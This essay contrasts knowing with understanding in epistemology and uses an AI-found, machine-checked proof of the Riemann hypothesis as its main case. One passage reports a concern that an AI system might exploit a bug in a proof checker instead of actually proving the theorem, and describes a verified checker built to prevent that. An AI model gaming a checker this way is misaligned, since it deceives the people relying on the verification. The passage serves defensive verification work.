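# Testing whether an explanation gives understanding, when the explainer knows more than we do

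## Knowing that something is true and understanding it

To understand something is to see why it is so, or how its parts fit together, and not merely to accept that it is so. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, usually approach understanding by comparing it with knowledge. A person can know a lot and understand little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows very little. The difference matters whenever one person explains something to another, because the explanation may give the listener a correct belief without any understanding.

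The usual illustration is a house fire, which Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* quotes in the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's 2010 version. A family's house has burned down because of faulty wiring, and the father understands why. When his young son asks what happened, the father tells him it was the wiring. The boy believes this, it is true, and he heard it from someone who knows, so by ordinary standards he now knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But he doesn't understand why it burned down, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, whereas his father can picture a damaged cable overheating and setting fire to the timber beside it.

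Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, disagrees. He retells the story with a fire chief as the informant and separates two ways a child might take the chief's word. The child might merely accept the sentence and repeat it to his friends, or he might see that, other things being equal, the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. On Grimm's view, a child who sees this already has some understanding, and the chief has more because he can also say what it was about the wiring that started the fire. Grimm compares this to chopping onions. Most people whose eyes water understand why, since they can see that the onions are responsible. A chemist who can name the sulphur compounds understands it better, and would expect any other vegetable containing them to cause tears too.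 If only the chemist's account counted as understanding, someone could also demand the physics underneath the chemistry, and most everyday understanding would no longer count.

Grimm wonders whether the first child is possible. A child who can only repeat the sentence may no more believe it than a parrot would, or may believe only that whatever the chief said is true. So the two philosophers disagree partly about where understanding starts, but they agree that the chief has something that a child who merely repeats the sentence lacks. Grimm's account has the practical advantage of letting us ask how much a learner has understood.

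### Knowing that, understanding why, understanding a subject

Knowing that something is true means standing in the right relation to a single statement. A person can have this knowledge while knowing little else about the subject. Someone who looks out of the window knows that it is raining, but may have no idea why it is raining or what rain consists of. The boy's knowledge is of this kind, even though the statement he knows contains the word "because".

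Understanding-why concerns one particular thing, such as this fire, and consists in seeing why it happened. Understanding of a subject is wider: a person can understand American history, or lung cancer, and has then grasped how the parts of the whole depend on one another. Philosophers call this objectual understanding, because a noun follows the verb. The two often work together. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, describe a cancer specialist who works out why a drug trial gave the results it did. She can do so because she already understands the disease and needs only to fit in the details of the trial. (People also say "I understand that the meeting is at two", but this is mostly another way of saying that they know it.)

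An explanation, as meant here, answers a why-question by showing what the thing in question depends on. The dependence is often causal, as with the wiring and the fire, but it need not be. In an example Grimm borrows from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on the death of her husband Socrates, though nothing travelled from his cell to her to make her a widow. The beauty of a painting may depend on its colours in yet another way. The explainer offers an explanation in words or diagrams, but understanding is a state of the learner, and even a perfectly correct explanation can leave the learner without it.

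Philosophers usually call what the learner must add "grasping", the mental hold on a connection that separates understanding from mere acceptance. They have not agreed on what grasping is. Some identify it with abilities, such as being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Others, Hannon reports, suspect that grasping a correct explanation is simply knowing it, which would make the separate term unnecessary.

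That suspicion belongs to a larger dispute over whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Aristotle thought that to understand a thing is to know its cause. One argument against him involves luck. Suppose you ask a fire officer why your house burned down, and he correctly tells you that it was the wiring. Unknown to you, everyone else at the scene in a fire officer's uniform is an impostor who would have given you a false story. Pritchard holds that you now understand why the house burned down but do not know why, because you could so easily have asked one of them instead.

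Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo found no such split when they put cases of this sort to ordinary people in 2018. In one of their experiments, which Hannon describes, a visitor to a blacksmith's shop sees a hammer strike a chestnut and the chestnut explode. In the lucky version, the blow is the cause, but on nearly every other occasion the heat of the anvil would have burst the nut first. Some participants rated how far she knew why it exploded and others how far she understood why, and the ratings did not differ significantly in any of the four versions. These ratings measure how people use the words "know" and "understand". They count against Pritchard's argument, which also starts from what it seems natural to say about a case, even though a philosopher may reply that people use the words loosely. They don't affect the contrast between the boy and the father, which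 doesn't involve luck.

### How epistemologists lost the topic and came back to it

The word "epistemology" comes from the Greek *episteme*, which translators long rendered as "knowledge". From the late 1970s, several scholars of ancient philosophy, including Myles Burnyeat and Julia Annas, argued that "understanding" is a closer translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) summarizes their reasoning. Knowledge as we now think of it can be easy to acquire and piecemeal, whereas a person with *episteme* has a systematic grasp of a subject. For Aristotle, that person must grasp a thing's cause as well as know the thing. "Understanding" is still an imperfect translation, because Plato and Aristotle set the standard very high, up to a grasp of the first principles of reality, while we say that someone understands why a coffee cup spilled.

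It is uncertain why later philosophers turned to knowledge of single statements. Ancient scepticism may have pushed them that way by putting even humble beliefs in doubt. The European wars of religion may also have done so, by making it urgent to tell good claims to knowledge from bad ones. In the philosophy of science, Carl Hempel was a separate obstacle. His work in the 1960s did much to make explanation a respectable subject, but he associated understanding with a psychological effect on the audience and wanted to keep it out of the theory of explanation. Michael Friedman answered in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, belief, and that few people conclude from this that knowledge is merely subjective.

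Epistemologists' interest in understanding revived around 2000. Catherine Elgin argued that much of what we admire in science and art aims at understanding, so a theory confined to knowledge cannot account for it. Linda Zagzebski, who studied the intellectual virtues, or excellences of mind, thought it one-sided to study those that lead to knowledge and ignore understanding and wisdom. In a 2003 book, Jonathan Kvanvig claimed that understanding is more valuable than any of its ingredients, such as truth or justification, but that knowledge is not more valuable than the ingredients of knowledge. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, attributes the revival partly to attempts to define knowledge, which had produced an ever longer list of good qualities a belief might have and led philosophers to ask which were worth having.

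### Whether understanding is worth more

Understanding why a feather fell to the left rather than the right is not obviously better than knowing some momentous fact. Grimm therefore compares each piece of understanding with the corresponding piece of knowledge. For example, one person understands why a house burned down, while another knows only that it burned down because of faulty wiring. Similarly, two students may both know Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, but one has learned the formula by rote while the other sees how a change in one quantity changes the others.

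Pritchard's first reason for preferring understanding to knowledge as the goal of inquiry is curiosity. If a reliable source tells you that the moon's gravity makes the tides rise and fall, you know the cause, but Pritchard expects you to keep asking until you have some grip on how it produces the effect. Knowing the cause isn't enough to explain even why most coasts have two high tides a day when the moon passes overhead only once. If we stop inquiring only when we understand, then understanding seems a better candidate than knowledge for the goal of inquiry. This seems right for the tides but is less convincing for the time of the next train, where people want only the answer. Hannon himself holds that ordinary inquiry should aim at knowledge.

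Pritchard's other reason is that understanding is always an achievement. An achievement is a success that comes from one's own ability, and many philosophers think achievements are worth having for their own sake. Knowledge is not always an achievement. A visitor to Chicago who asks a local the way to the Sears Tower ends up with a true belief, but most of the credit belongs to the local. Pritchard argues that understanding always takes work by the person who comes to understand, because that person has to work out how the pieces of information fit together. Some successes, such as seeing that it is dark outside, are too trivial to admire, so he counts a success as an achievement only if it involves overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of ability.

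Carter and Gordon answer Pritchard with the example of Lauren, who finds that a tumble-dryer has stopped working because it is unplugged. She understands why it stopped, but she has overcome no real obstacle and shown no special skill. They contrast this with another of her problems, working out why M-theory, a proposal in fundamental physics, needs eleven dimensions when string theories need ten. Only someone of considerable ability could do that. A defender of Pritchard could deny that Lauren understands why the dryer stopped, but Carter and Gordon point out that we would then have to deny much of the understanding we ordinarily credit to people.

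The dryer example suggests that the value of understanding lies somewhere other than in each single "because". Carter and Gordon place it in rich understanding of a subject, which covers a wide field and lets a person answer many questions and fit in new information easily. Lauren can notice a loose plug without understanding electricity, but she cannot understand the eleven dimensions without understanding much of the surrounding physics. Hu (2021), in *The Epistemic Value of Understanding-why*, instead defends the view that the value of true belief is enough to explain the value of understanding.

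There is also a practical reason to want understanding, and it holds whichever of them is right. A person who sees what depends on what can predict and control things. The father in the story, unlike his son, could check the wiring of the next house before the family moved in. Grimm concedes that this practical motive is harder to doubt than the purely intellectual one.

### Checking a claim and checking an explanation

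Knowledge is easier to test than understanding in one respect, because for many statements a procedure can settle whether they are true without anyone understanding why. We call such a statement a checkable claim. A proof written out in full is checkable because each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a clerk or a computer program can go through it line by line. We can check a prediction that an eclipse will begin at a certain minute by watching for it, and a stated weight by putting the object on a scale.

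If you can check a claim in this way, it doesn't matter whether its source is trustworthy. Suppose a stranger tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Finding those factors takes some effort, but you can confirm them with one multiplication, even if the stranger is a habitual liar. You still have to trust the procedure, since a faulty scale or a slip in the arithmetic would mislead you. The check also doesn't give you insight into why the claim is true. In Grimm's example, someone who learns from a calculator that 207 plus 86 is 293 knows the answer, but has not thereby seen that it had to be 293.

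An investigator can test the claim that the wiring caused the fire by examining the cable for damage and finding out whether the circuit was live. These checks could all succeed without improving the boy's understanding. The learner's reaction cannot replace them, because it does not depend on whether the account is true. Grimm imagines listening to the fire chief and remarks that he would have accepted the explanation just as readily if the chief had wrongly blamed a stray cigarette. An explanation can therefore fail because it is false, even if the learner follows it perfectly, or because the learner can only recite it, even if it is true.

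Distrust of the explainer raises a further problem. Finnur Dellsén has argued that someone who correctly grasps how a car engine works still understands it even if misleading evidence suggests that the teacher is unreliable. Hannon is sceptical of such arguments. But even if Dellsén is right, the learner still has to find out whether the explanation is correct. With 8,051, we can check the stranger's answer by multiplying, so we don't have to trust the stranger. What check could show both that an explanation is correct and that the learner has understood it?

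## When a checked answer is enough: the computer-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Sometimes a correct answer is all anyone needs, and then there is no reason to test whether anyone understands it. So we should ask what we want the answer for before we look for a test of understanding. The clearest case comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. By the next day, experts had established that the proof was correct, though nobody had read all of it.

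### What Alpöge proved

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. We can predict how common primes should be on average, though not the next prime from the ones before it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that if the hypothesis is true, the actual primes never stray too far from that average pattern.

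Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, and mathematicians extend it by a standard method to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so we can picture it as a point on a plane. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, called the "nontrivial" zeros. Riemann's hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, so they all lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. An online database contains more than 103 billion of these zeros, all on the line, according to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026). No finite list can rule out an exception further up, but Alpöge's proof does. The proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions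 closely related to the zeta function. Mathematicians call this wider result the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of computer code, in a language called Lean, rather than an ordinary paper, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A prose version existed, but Alpöge thought it unreadable. He first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking. It is actually about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

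### What Lean checks

In Lean, a mathematician can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, starting from the axioms, the few statements that need no proof. Because the kernel could have a bug, Lean's developers advise people to export a proof and run it through other checkers too, in the hope that they won't share the same bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes why this became urgent in 2026. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and several turned up in the kernel and the other checkers. Some people also worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding the proof it had been asked for. Breitner has never seen one do this unprompted, but he built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it will never accept a proof of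 a false statement.

No checker can determine whether a statement is the one that people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Stating it in Lean takes only two lines, but they are easy to get wrong because Lean's natural numbers include 0. A version that fails to exclude 0 is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a meaningful statement, although nobody could prove it. An error that made the statement too weak would do more harm, because the result could be much easier to prove than the real theorem.

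The post set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Eight days later Alpöge released his, and the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, used the same questions to certify it. Their answers are in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

They first checked whether the statement was right. This was easy, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted. It can be much harder for other theorems. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate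 of them. The same post mentions 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code that month. For around 38 of them, the code doesn't contain the main theorem. So someone still has to understand what a checkable claim means, even if nobody has to understand why it is true.

Next, the code had to compile, meaning Lean had to process the whole library without errors. Compiling a library this large takes a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked the Xena author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the author would not vouch for anything until Anthropic provided access to a 96-core machine. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file.

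They also had to check that the code proved that statement and not one that only looked like it. The code might have redefined a familiar term somewhere in its 17 million lines. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

The last question was whether the proof itself was valid. The exported proof passed Lean's own kernel, con-leche, a similar checker called con-ron, and several more that other people had written in different programming languages. Because these programs worked on an inert export, malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He found that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems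 relied on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and that a second kernel found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations.

Nobody had to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic for any of this, just as nobody has to trust the stranger who factorises 8,051. By contrast, people could read the 940-page proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo announced on the same day as Alpöge, all of it human work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their AI coding agents translated Masullo's proof into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

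### What was missing

The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Mathematicians were like the boy who knows from his father that faulty wiring burned the house down, but they had far better grounds for their belief than he did.

They did know the outline of the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki mapped it within hours in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which shows where the difficulty lies. We can take a certain weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to x, and subtract the value we would expect from the average pattern. If every nontrivial zero lies on the critical line, the remainder differs from a fixed number by at most about 0.05 times the square root of x. A zero to the right of the line, with real part 0.6 for example, would add a wave whose height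 grows like x to the power 0.6, which would eventually outgrow the square root. So if we can show that remainders of this kind stay low enough over long enough stretches, there can be no zeros to the right of the line. There can be none to the left either, because the zeros come in mirror-image pairs.

Number theorists understand that part well. The hard part is showing that the remainders stay low. The proof establishes an upper bound for certain combinations of them. It uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, along with deep results from other parts of number theory. The checkers confirmed every step, but nobody could yet explain, in a way that others could follow, why such chains keep the remainders low.

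### Attempts to digest the proof

The Fields medalist Terence Tao uses "digestion" to mean making a proof something that other mathematicians can absorb and build on. This began the day after the release, when Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide, followed a day later by a 265-page version. He wrote both with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He does not prove the main inequality, but reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. He proves none of them outright, and lists what he takes from the Lean code. He works through the simplest case in full.

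A reader of the guide can see how the hypothesis would follow from the thirteen statements, but has to take those statements on trust. The guide is also less reliable than the proof, because it is a working draft in ordinary prose, which Lean cannot check. An AI system's mistake in describing the argument could go unnoticed, even though the argument is sound.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and its readable edition about 300,000. The shorter proof bears out Alpöge's guess, quoted by Landymore, that most of the original was unnecessary. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all of them accepted it. Sernau's version derives every step, but it is still mainly for computers. At 40 lines to the page, even the readable edition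 would fill 7,500 pages. McBurnett lists two shorter texts for human readers, a 45-page outline of Sernau's proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, who says exactly which steps he still takes on trust.

On 2 December, Olga Holtz built on both Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which gives a short derivation using only "inert" primes, the ones that stay prime in a particular larger number system. (If we allow the square root of −1, for example, 3 stays prime but 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i).) She needs to control an average of a weighted sum over these primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. These points are enough because a zero to the right of the critical line would still affect the average there. She gathers the remaining arithmetic into a single estimate, and says that she does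 not derive the bound for one part of it, the "signed finite-place contribution".

Twelve days after the release, Holtz had made the argument from the bound to the hypothesis short, but her account still lacked part of the reason the bound holds. That missing part contains Buzzard's "why".

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Mathematicians had a smaller version of this dispute after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The proof took 1,200 hours of computing time. An essay in Boston Review recounts that nobody seriously doubted the reasoning behind the calculations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that accepting the proof meant changing what "proof" means. The mathematician Frank Bonsall considered our own understanding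 the essential element of a proof, and objected that we cannot gain it if part of the argument is hidden in a box.

In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof that the greengrocer's way of stacking oranges is the most efficient possible, with the help of a very long computer program. The referees worked on it for years before giving up, exhausted. Hales then led an eleven-year project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check, and at the end he said, rightly, that the referees' opinion about its correctness no longer mattered. But the Fields medallist William Thurston had argued in 1994 that mathematicians should judge their work by whether it helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not by how many theorems it produces. Geordie Williamson connected the two concerns in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, summarised in *ICM 2026* (Freiberger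 and Thomas, 2026). He said that having a proof was for centuries a good sign of having understood, but that it has become a less reliable one since the four-colour theorem.

The Riemann proof separates proving a theorem from understanding it much further. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. They conclude that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, and they also argue that it needs these qualities to justify belief. In their view, proofs are special because we can in principle check them ourselves, without taking anyone's word.

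That argument from independence is weaker than it looks. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks on Alpöge's proof using the scripts Rubinstein has published. They rely on software and hardware, but don't have to take Alpöge's word. Readers of a long human proof depend on others too. De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians borrow tools from fields they don't know well, and that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Their case is better as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof. We can accept that account and still say that Alpöge proved the theorem and that nobody has yet explained it.

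The opposing view is that correctness is enough for now and the ideas can come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities roughly took this view when they congratulated Alpöge and looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas in his proof. Two earlier results support them. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to show that slightly more than two thirds of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of slightly more than 5/12. By November, in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) had found a new proof based on two older papers and asked whether someone could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude.

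The other result is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that allows zeros off the critical line but keeps them a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. OpenAI announced an AI proof of it on 6 October 2026. Within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had worked through the argument and found a surprising combination of well-known ideas. Some of them had a head start because they had pioneered techniques the proof uses. A proof whose ideas are unfamiliar to everyone may take far longer to understand, and someone has to be willing to do the work.

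That willingness concerns Tao. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and finally putting its best form into textbooks. AI speeds up the early stages most, so Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can absorb them. Better writing by AI would not entirely solve this. In a human proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows the reader where the difficulty lies, while a text that is too smooth makes the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao recalls struggling through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain and learning Bourgain's way of thinking as a result.

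Tao accepts that formal verification establishes correctness, but he would still call a verified proof incomplete if no human can explain it properly. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He wrote this in August, three months before the Riemann proof. Alpöge has said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so under this rule he would probably have had to wait to publish. The delay would have kept other mathematicians from using the theorem or starting to simplify the proof.

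In September, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, raised the same concern in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They thought the companies' race to solve these problems was harming mathematics.

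### Using the theorem and extending the method

Much of this disagreement goes away once we ask what someone wants to do with the result. If you only need the theorem to be true, the verified statement is enough, provided you know what it means and the check did not depend on whoever gave you the proof. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", as Yates notes, and they can now drop the "if" without reading Alpöge's code. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but could guarantee its answers only if the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true. The guarantee now holds for everyone who runs the test, whether or not they understand the proof.

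You need the explanation when you want to go beyond what the statement covers. *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) describes a series of generalisations. The next one, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, makes a similar claim about larger number systems, and Alpöge's theorem does not settle it. To find out whether his method would, someone has to work out which steps depend on special features of the ordinary whole numbers. Ye's question about the two older papers also required the explanation, because only someone who knows which ideas a proof depends on can tell whether they were available earlier.

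AI systems complicate this rule because they can extend a method too. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the release, Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems. Axiom uses AI agents to produce its proofs, so people could have a second theorem they can use and still have no explanation of the first. A mathematician still has to learn what theta lifts do in this problem to judge for herself whether they would help with another, and judging new cases is one of the main things understanding lets people do.

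## What a person who understands can do

An examiner can only find out whether an explanation has worked by setting the learner tasks, so she first needs to know what people who understand something can do that others can't. Several philosophers have tried to identify these abilities, mostly to explain what "grasping" is.

The example here is a clock whose pendulum hangs on a steel rod. It keeps good time in spring but loses a few seconds a day in summer. Warmth makes the rod slightly longer, and a longer pendulum takes longer to swing. The hands move a fixed amount with each swing, so they fall behind.

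### Why agreeing is not enough

A learner can agree with all of this and still not grasp it, like the boy who believed that faulty wiring had burned the house down but had no idea how it could. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, doubts that accepting more statements would be enough. He gives the example of a student whose teacher says that the key to a proof is that one number is divisible by another. The student believes this and still doesn't see why the theorem follows. The teacher can add a statement about how the steps connect, and the student can believe that too, but Grimm thinks this could go on indefinitely without the student grasping the proof. Someone who accepted every line of Alpöge's verified code would be in the same position. So an examiner learns little by asking whether the learner agrees with the explanation or can repeat it.

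### Hills's six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills has given a detailed list of what grasping a reason involves. She is mainly interested in moral understanding, and Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, uses the example of giving money to charity. The conclusion is that giving is good, and the reason is that it helps people in great need. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the full list from her earlier work. A person who understands why the conclusion is true can:

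1. follow someone else's explanation of it
2. explain it in her own words
3. draw the conclusion, or at least that it is probably true, from the reason
4. draw the matching conclusion from a similar reason in a similar case
5. give the right reason when she hears the conclusion
6. give the right reason when she hears the conclusion of a similar case.

The similar cases best distinguish understanding from memory. Anyone who has memorised "giving is good because it helps people in great need" can supply either half of the sentence when she hears the other, but she can't work out from memory alone what to think about a very inefficient charity or about other ways of helping people.

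Hills counts all six abilities as necessary, though she allows that people can have them to different degrees and that some cases may require more. The second ability is the most doubtful requirement. A clockmaker might be able to correct any pendulum clock without being able to say much about why her methods work, and Grimm has argued that understanding can be inarticulate in this way. An examiner who accepts only verbal explanations could therefore miss some understanding. Paulina Sliwa objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that the list is too narrow because it leaves out how much first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. Her objection is fair for a moral subject like charity but weaker for a subject like clocks.

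### Following a change through a causal map

Grimm's own account of grasping draws on the philosopher of science James Woodward, who emphasises the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. Someone who grasps how the clock depends on the weather can say what it would have done in a cold summer.

In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Grimm explains this ability with causal maps. Each point on the map stands for something that can vary, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. We can draw a map for the clock. The weight at the bottom of the pendulum, called the bob, rests on a nut, and turning the nut raises or lowers the bob.

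- room temperature → length of pendulum → time per swing → speed of hands
- position of nut → length of pendulum
- room temperature → reading on the wall thermometer

Suppose the room warms by 10 degrees Celsius. Steel lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree, so the pendulum becomes about 120 millionths longer. The time per swing is proportional to the square root of the length, so it grows by only half as much, about 60 millionths. Over a day of 86,400 seconds, the clock loses about five seconds.

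We can also change something in the middle of the map. If the owner raises the bob, the pendulum becomes shorter and the clock speeds up. The room doesn't get any cooler, because no arrow runs from the pendulum back to the temperature. If she warms the thermometer in her hand, its reading rises and the clock runs as before.

The thermometer shows why the arrows matter. All summer, the clock runs slow when the thermometer reads high, so someone who had noticed only this pattern could predict the clock's speed quite well from the thermometer. Her prediction would fail if somebody warmed the thermometer with a hand, because that would raise the reading without slowing the clock. Grimm calls such maps "mobile" because every point can take different values. To grasp one properly, a person has to be able to imagine changing a value and work out what else would change and what would not.

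### Using a theory without calculating

A learner doesn't need the arithmetic about millionths to understand the clock, and she could get that arithmetic right without understanding much. In 2005, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks suggested that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline without doing an exact calculation. One of their examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. A physicist can see, before writing down an equation, that heating a gas in a closed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

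A student fails de Regt's criterion if she can put numbers into the pendulum formula but can't tell whether the clock will gain or lose time without calculating. An examiner can detect this by asking for the direction of a change and forbidding calculation. The criterion also applies to particular people, since a theory that is intelligible to one scientist may not be to another with different skills. This makes it suitable for testing what an explanation has done for a given learner.

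Daniel Wilkenfeld, one of the researchers behind the exploding-chestnut experiment, argues in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one can alter in useful ways. The alterations need only be mental, so an astronomer can understand a star without being able to do anything to it. Part of this ability is correcting small mistakes. For example, a learner may think that a clock's pendulum drives its hands. When she hears that a falling weight drives them and the pendulum only sets the pace, she should be able to change that part of her representation and keep the rest of her explanation.

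Wilkenfeld lets the standard for understanding vary with the setting. A student may count as understanding a historical event in an introductory class but not in a room full of experts. The philosopher J. Adam Carter objects that the student still understands the event, only less well than the experts. Carter's description is easier for an examiner to use, because she can report how much a learner understands without deciding whose standard applies.

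None of this settles whether the learner's picture has to be true. *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) treats accuracy and ability as two separate scales for judging understanding. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (Søndergaard, 2023) drops the accuracy requirement altogether.

### Whether these abilities are anything more than knowledge

Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan think that this literature overstates how special understanding is. They agree that people who understand can do things, but Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge takes ability too. In her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, I know that a traffic light is red only if I would also have got the colour right had the light been another colour.

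Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". He sees nothing in grasping beyond what scientists do when they test explanations, drop the ones that fail and keep the ones with good support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his argument as follows. Someone who understands why something is so has a true belief that one fact explains another, and she must have reached it through reliable thinking. To be reliable about explanations, her thinking has to distinguish better ones from worse ones. Understanding therefore requires a reliable ability to evaluate explanations, and Khalifa thinks any useful notion of grasping must include this ability.

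In *Understanding the Progress of Science*, the philosopher C. D. McCoy argues against reducing understanding to knowledge. McCoy's reason is that memorising a textbook is not enough for understanding a theory, because understanding it means applying it to problems. Khalifa can accept that memorising is not enough, since someone who has only memorised sentences has not evaluated any explanations.

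McCoy also uses Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts that P is true, that if P is true then Q is true, and that Q follows from these two statements. But he won't conclude that Q is true, however many further premises Achilles gives him. McCoy takes the story to show that no amount of knowledge can replace the ability to infer. That seems right, but it doesn't distinguish understanding from ordinary knowledge. The tortoise couldn't gain ordinary knowledge by reasoning either, and Sullivan's point was that ordinary knowledge already depends on abilities.

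Hills argues more directly that a person could have all the extra pieces of knowledge and still lack the judgement to form new true beliefs about related cases. Christoph Kelp offers an opposing case, in which a being knows everything, including which statements follow from which, but is completely passive and never draws an inference or makes a prediction. Kelp thinks this being understands everything, and concludes that manipulating representations cannot be necessary for understanding. Hills or Wilkenfeld could deny that the being understands, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement.

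An examiner can set a test without first settling whether understanding is knowledge or ability. *Is Understanding Reducible?* points out that the two views are compatible, because understanding may consist in abilities even if those abilities depend entirely on what a person knows. Grimm combines the views by classing understanding as knowledge but holding that some beliefs involve more than accepting a statement. Even Kelp's theory ties understanding to tasks. He holds that a person understands a subject when her knowledge is complete and well connected enough that she would probably succeed at whatever tasks the situation calls for, provided she has the skills to carry them out.

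The dispute matters more when a learner gets something wrong. Suppose she can't say what the clock will do in an unheated hall in winter. If understanding is only knowledge, the examiner should look for a missing fact, perhaps that steel shrinks when it cools. If Hills is right, the learner may have every fact but be unable to put them together, and telling her more may not help. Khalifa's account also suggests adding the task of choosing between rival explanations to Hills's list.

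### Measuring how much someone understands

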